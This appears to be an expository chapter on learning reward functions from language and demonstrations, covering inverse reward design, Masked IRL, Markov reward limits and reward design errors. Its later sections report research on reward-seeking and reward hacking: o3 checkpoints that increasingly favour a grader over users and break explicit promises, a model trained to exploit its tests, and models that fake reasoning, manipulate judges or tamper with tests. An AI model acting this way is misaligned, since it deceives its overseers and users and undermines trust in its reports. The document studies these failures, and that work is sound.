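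Inverse reward design starts from a formula, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the way people interpret sentences. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference works only if the speaker thought of the alternative. If Alice had watched the robot cross the grass and written no penalty, the omission would have suggested that she didn't mind, but the missing penalty for lava is no evidence of what she wants, because she never considered lava. To tell these cases apart, a robot that interprets instructions needs to know which alternatives the speaker considered.

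### Preferences in what people say

The instructions in most earlier systems were commands, but people also praise, complain and explain. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, tried to learn a person's preferences from all of these. They assume that each feature of a situation, such as a pink square, has a hidden weight w, and that the feeling in a sentence reflects the weights of whatever the sentence is about:

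sentiment ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on measure how much each feature is involved. Praise or blame, such as "Good job", refers to what the agent has just done. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to a different action, and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" refers directly to a feature.

Suppose a robot collects two pink squares and a blue circle, and its teacher then writes praise that scores +17. The program learns only that 2w_pink + w_blue is about 17, so the pink and blue weights could be 8 and 1, or 5 and 7. A sentence about pink squares alone would resolve this ambiguity, which helps to explain why educational research generally finds descriptive feedback most effective.

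To see how people teach, the researchers paired up 208 crowd workers. In each pair, one worker steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. The other, who alone could see the shapes' values, sent messages after each of ten rounds. Praise or blame appeared in 63% of rounds and descriptions in 34%. Only 6% contained anything like a command, so a system that accepted only commands would have learned very little from these teachers. The game partly explains the low figure, because it is easier to write that pink squares are valuable than to describe the best route.

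Sumers and colleagues then had new teachers train three programs, all of which learned from the messages. The best program, which also made some assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid, came close to human learners, even though only the humans could see their scores. But for two of the programs, including the best one, the researchers had to specify by hand which words referred to which features.

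The choice of words can reveal a preference. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". An ordinary instruction follower books that flight and learns nothing for next time. If the flight was also the most expensive, inverse reinforcement learning might infer from its features that the customer likes expensive flights, even though the customer mentioned the airline and not the price.

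Lin and colleagues assume that a speaker has two aims, to get the right flight now and to describe a lasting preference. If u is the sentence, θ the preference and M the list of flights, then

P(u | θ, M) = α P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ),

where α is the weight on getting the right flight now. Suppose the customer either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, with even odds. Both "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" would identify the same flight, so P_action is 0.5 for either customer. As a description of a preference, suppose the JetBlue fan would use the first phrase 90% of the time and the other customer 10%. With α = 0.5, the sentence has a probability of 0.7 from the JetBlue fan and 0.3 from the other customer, so the odds move to 7 to 3. With α = 1, which counts only the flight, they stay even.

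The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games in which one player, the customer, had hidden preferences and another booked flights. Their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated sentences only as descriptions of actions. They tested it on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best, so the gain might be smaller with less helpful speakers. Even in these games, many messages left some of the customer's preferences unspecified. For example, a customer could identify a flight by asking for "one stop that is short" without indicating how much extra they would pay for it.

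### Masked IRL

Demonstrations and language instructions can each supply information that the other leaves out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) combines them for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't specify what the robot should avoid. If the user instead guides the arm along a curved path without saying anything, it is unclear whether the curve was meant to avoid the laptop, approach the person, or just look smooth.

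The method first gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then tries to explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, GPT-5 rewrites "Stay away" as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the arm and its surroundings as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The resulting list of 1s and 0s is the mask, m.

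The reward network learns from demonstrations in much the same way as LC-RL, but with an additional loss. For each state s and instruction l, a program changes one number j at a time and measures how much the reward moves:

L_mask = Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with j changed | l) − r(s | l)|.

If changing the person's position moves the reward from 0.8 to 0.5, and the mask marks that position as irrelevant, the loss is 0.3. Training therefore reduces the reward's dependence on the person's position. For the laptop's position, the factor 1 − m_j is zero, so the reward can depend on it without adding to the loss.

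In simulation, LC-RL needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL to perform comparably. Deleting the numbers that GPT-4o judged irrelevant worked less well than Masked IRL, because GPT-4o's mistakes removed information the network needed. On a real robot arm, Masked IRL's paths fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than LC-RL's did.

GPT-5's rewritten instructions included the correct one 76.4% of the time. Rewriting raised the masks' F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.88 for instructions that were clear from the start. The test was fairly easy because a program generated the vague instructions and each concerned only one of three objects, while a kitchen contains many more things to avoid.

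Masked IRL marks whatever the clarified instruction does not concern as irrelevant and trains the reward to ignore it. If a user mentions only the laptop, the network learns that the distance between hot coffee and a person's face doesn't matter. Under inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have the robot remain unsure whether it matters. The mask makes learning much faster when the speaker has mentioned everything important, but could be harmful otherwise. In the simulation, the instructions described what the simulated users cared about, so the results provide little evidence about such omissions.

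### Can behaviour reveal preferences at all?

Stuart Armstrong argues that no amount of observation can reveal what a person wants unless the observer also assumes something about how the person makes mistakes. Under the formula that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used for an imperfect demonstrator, a person with β = 1 who chooses between options worth 2 and 0 picks the first about 88% of the time. A person with the opposite preferences, for whom the options are worth −2 and 0, also picks the first about 88% of the time if β = −1, which means they tend to choose what they like least. Every inverse reinforcement learning method in use assumes that β is positive, which rules out the second person.

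In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong describes an objection from Stuart Russell about a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by accident. Armstrong agrees, but says he has tried to lose to his young daughter and failed. To distinguish the two situations, an observer needs to know more than the moves, including that people usually want to beat computers for large prizes and often want to encourage their children.

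Language models have picked up much of this knowledge from human text, and Armstrong suggests that they can supply the missing assumptions. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a poor move and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake, the answer was that he definitely did. When the opponent was his daughter, the answer was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

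These answers are sensible, but the second prompt already included Kasparov's motive, which was to encourage his daughter. Masked IRL is a better test because GPT-5 had to infer the motive from a path. It also shows how such assumptions enter in practice, since the method relies on people having a reason when they leave the shortest path.

Armstrong attaches the conditions that the model's words refer to the right things in the world and that its concepts extend to new situations as a person's would. One reader replied that the first condition would hardly be a problem for a capable enough model, because language already reflects the world so well. Another tried the same questions on an earlier version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback, and got mostly unhelpful answers. The assumptions therefore came partly from OpenAI's choices about whose feedback to use and how, and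 other choices might have produced different assumptions.

Armstrong's argument is sound, but it matters less in practice than it first appears to, because a robot can start from the assumptions in a language model, which are often good enough for everyday requests. These assumptions are least reliable when people disagree or the situation is new, and in those cases a designer cannot easily check them by watching more behaviour.

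### From words to reward

Even a perfectly clear instruction may have no matching reward function of the usual kind. Suppose a robot passes through door A and then door B, and can keep to the left or the right at each. The instruction is "Keep to the same side at both doors". A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, so the robot receives one amount at A and another at B. Write A_L for the reward for keeping left at door A, and so on. If left-left is to beat left-right, then

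A_L + B_L > A_L + B_R, which means that B_L > B_R.

If right-right is to beat right-left, then

A_R + B_R > A_R + B_L, which means that B_R > B_L.

They cannot both be true, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards at door B by the same factor.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. They prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets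 of policies probably don't resemble what people ask for, so these results don't show how often real instructions have this problem.

Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. But it requires a complete model of the environment and a precise list of acceptable policies, which is far more than a sentence provides. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both. This qualifies the hope Fu and colleagues expressed with their fruit-bowl detector that one reward can work in every house.

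Later work has looked for more general rules. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those where risk matters as well as the average outcome, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

The standard reply is to add memory. In *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues), the researchers use reward machines, which are small diagrams of states and transitions that keep track of what has happened so far. The machine for the two doors starts in a neutral state and moves to "left" or "right" when the robot passes door A. It then applies a different reward at door B in each case:

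| Machine state at door B | Reward for keeping left | Reward for keeping right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

If the agent can observe the machine's state as well as its surroundings, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms work. Abel and colleagues' theorem still holds for the original states, but the designer has changed what counts as a state. The HazardWorld interpreter used memory for the same reason, so that it could forbid water only after the agent had walked on grass.

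Camacho and colleagues show that programs can translate several formal languages, including linear temporal logic, into reward machines. They also say that a restricted form of English could be translated in principle. In one of their examples, "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" becomes a formula that requires the agent to be in the shed at every moment of the night. An agent one step from the door at nightfall has already failed, though most speakers would be satisfied if it hurried inside. Someone also still has to write or train a detector for each event the reward machine tracks, such as nightfall.

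### Rewards that fit one learner

Reward functions can usually express the tasks that engineers care about, but engineers often write the wrong one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, designed a reward for a simple game. The agent's goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry on a small grid, with food and water in different corners. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

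For 53% of participants, the best policy under their final reward did not solve the task in every layout. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. When food and water are far apart, the agent does best under this reward by staying near the water and collecting 0.5 on every step without ever eating, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose rewards this way, by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. Language models that write reward code have made a similar mistake by rewarding the same progress repeatedly.

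When food and water were close together, 83% of the rewards were correct. People wrote rewards that worked in the easy cases and failed in the hard ones, as inverse reward design assumes designers do.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fit rewards to one learning algorithm. They first tested this without participants, by training agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same game. The rewards' ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with their ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07). One reward scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C, and 30 more runs with each confirmed a large difference.

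In the study with people, 22 participants had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected an earlier reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some may have chosen badly, which the study can't rule out because the researchers didn't compare the rewards using each participant's own algorithm and settings. The study also covered only one small game and gave people an hour. Still, it suggests that a reward that works well in one experiment may contain adjustments that have nothing to do with the task. The same could happen in an automated search such as Eureka, which keeps whichever program works best in one training setup.

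### From reward to agent

A correct reward determines which behaviour earns reward, but not why the agent behaves that way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Running right had collected the coin during training, so the rewards did not distinguish the two goals. In the boat race, by contrast, the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

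Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied reward-seeking, their term for a goal that language models might learn, which is to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that has this goal acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend. Both receive the same reward, so training cannot favour the second model over the first.

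To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader. Simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. Instead, they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, these described a grader that rewards a compact way of writing Python lists while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences the other way round. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use the compact style, the gap is

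R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with users. The documents have to describe both parties, because when they described only one, models assumed the other agreed with it.

They tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified each one. They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' choices favored the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Their choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

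Another test concerned honesty. The model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often it did so, depending on what the documents said about the grader. In each case, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

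Højmark and colleagues compare such figures using log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so that a change from 90% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 59%. In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so that version's honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on believing that the grader was looking for honesty.

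Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests, and 33 for the ordinary model.

This is strong evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it comes from two families of models and mostly from programming tasks. The versions of o3 differed from the one OpenAI released, and safety training may change the result. The researchers cannot rule out that some documents were more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to the grader. They doubt that more training tasks would solve the problem, since a model that predicts its grader correctly will do well on those too.

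### Common sense and optimisation

Some researchers expect language models to use common sense to fill in most of what people want but don't say. The evidence for this is fairly good when the omissions are ordinary. GPT-3 could recognise stubborn bargaining from three examples, and GPT-5 could usually work out what a person wanted the robot to avoid. Both models are old, and newer ones should do better. If asked, a current model can probably list most of what the speaker left out of a request like the coffee on the desk.

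In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation will exploit whatever errors remain in the reward. They say a single score inevitably gives the same value to answers that differ in important ways, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake. If the fake is easier to produce, training will favour it. As models become more capable, they progress from exploiting surface features such as length to faking their reasoning, manipulating the judge and finally tampering with the tests.

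These views are less opposed than they seem, because one concerns typical cases and the other concerns the cases an agent seeks out. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to one bad attempt in 1,000. Someone who checks 100 attempts at random will probably find no errors and conclude that the judge understands the task. An agent that makes 5,000 varied attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one error, and will repeat it if that is easier than doing the task properly. This is why false positives in image rewards did so much damage, and why a judge's small bias towards a certain style can shape a model's answers.

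However, reward hacking does not always ruin the result, so Wang and colleagues go too far if that is what they mean by calling it inevitable. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a stronger judge, the share of undeserved credit stayed fairly low and did not grow during training. Whether an error matters depends on how easily the agent can reach it, how much reward it brings and how long training continues. A judge with better common sense makes fewer errors, so it also helps when an agent is optimising against it, though it offers no guarantee.

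Clearer instructions help much less with the gap between reward and agent. The late version of o3 understood what its developers wanted. The documents it had been given stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and its written reasoning often acknowledged the conflict before it broke the promise. A clearer instruction would have made little difference unless it also changed what the model expected the grader to reward.
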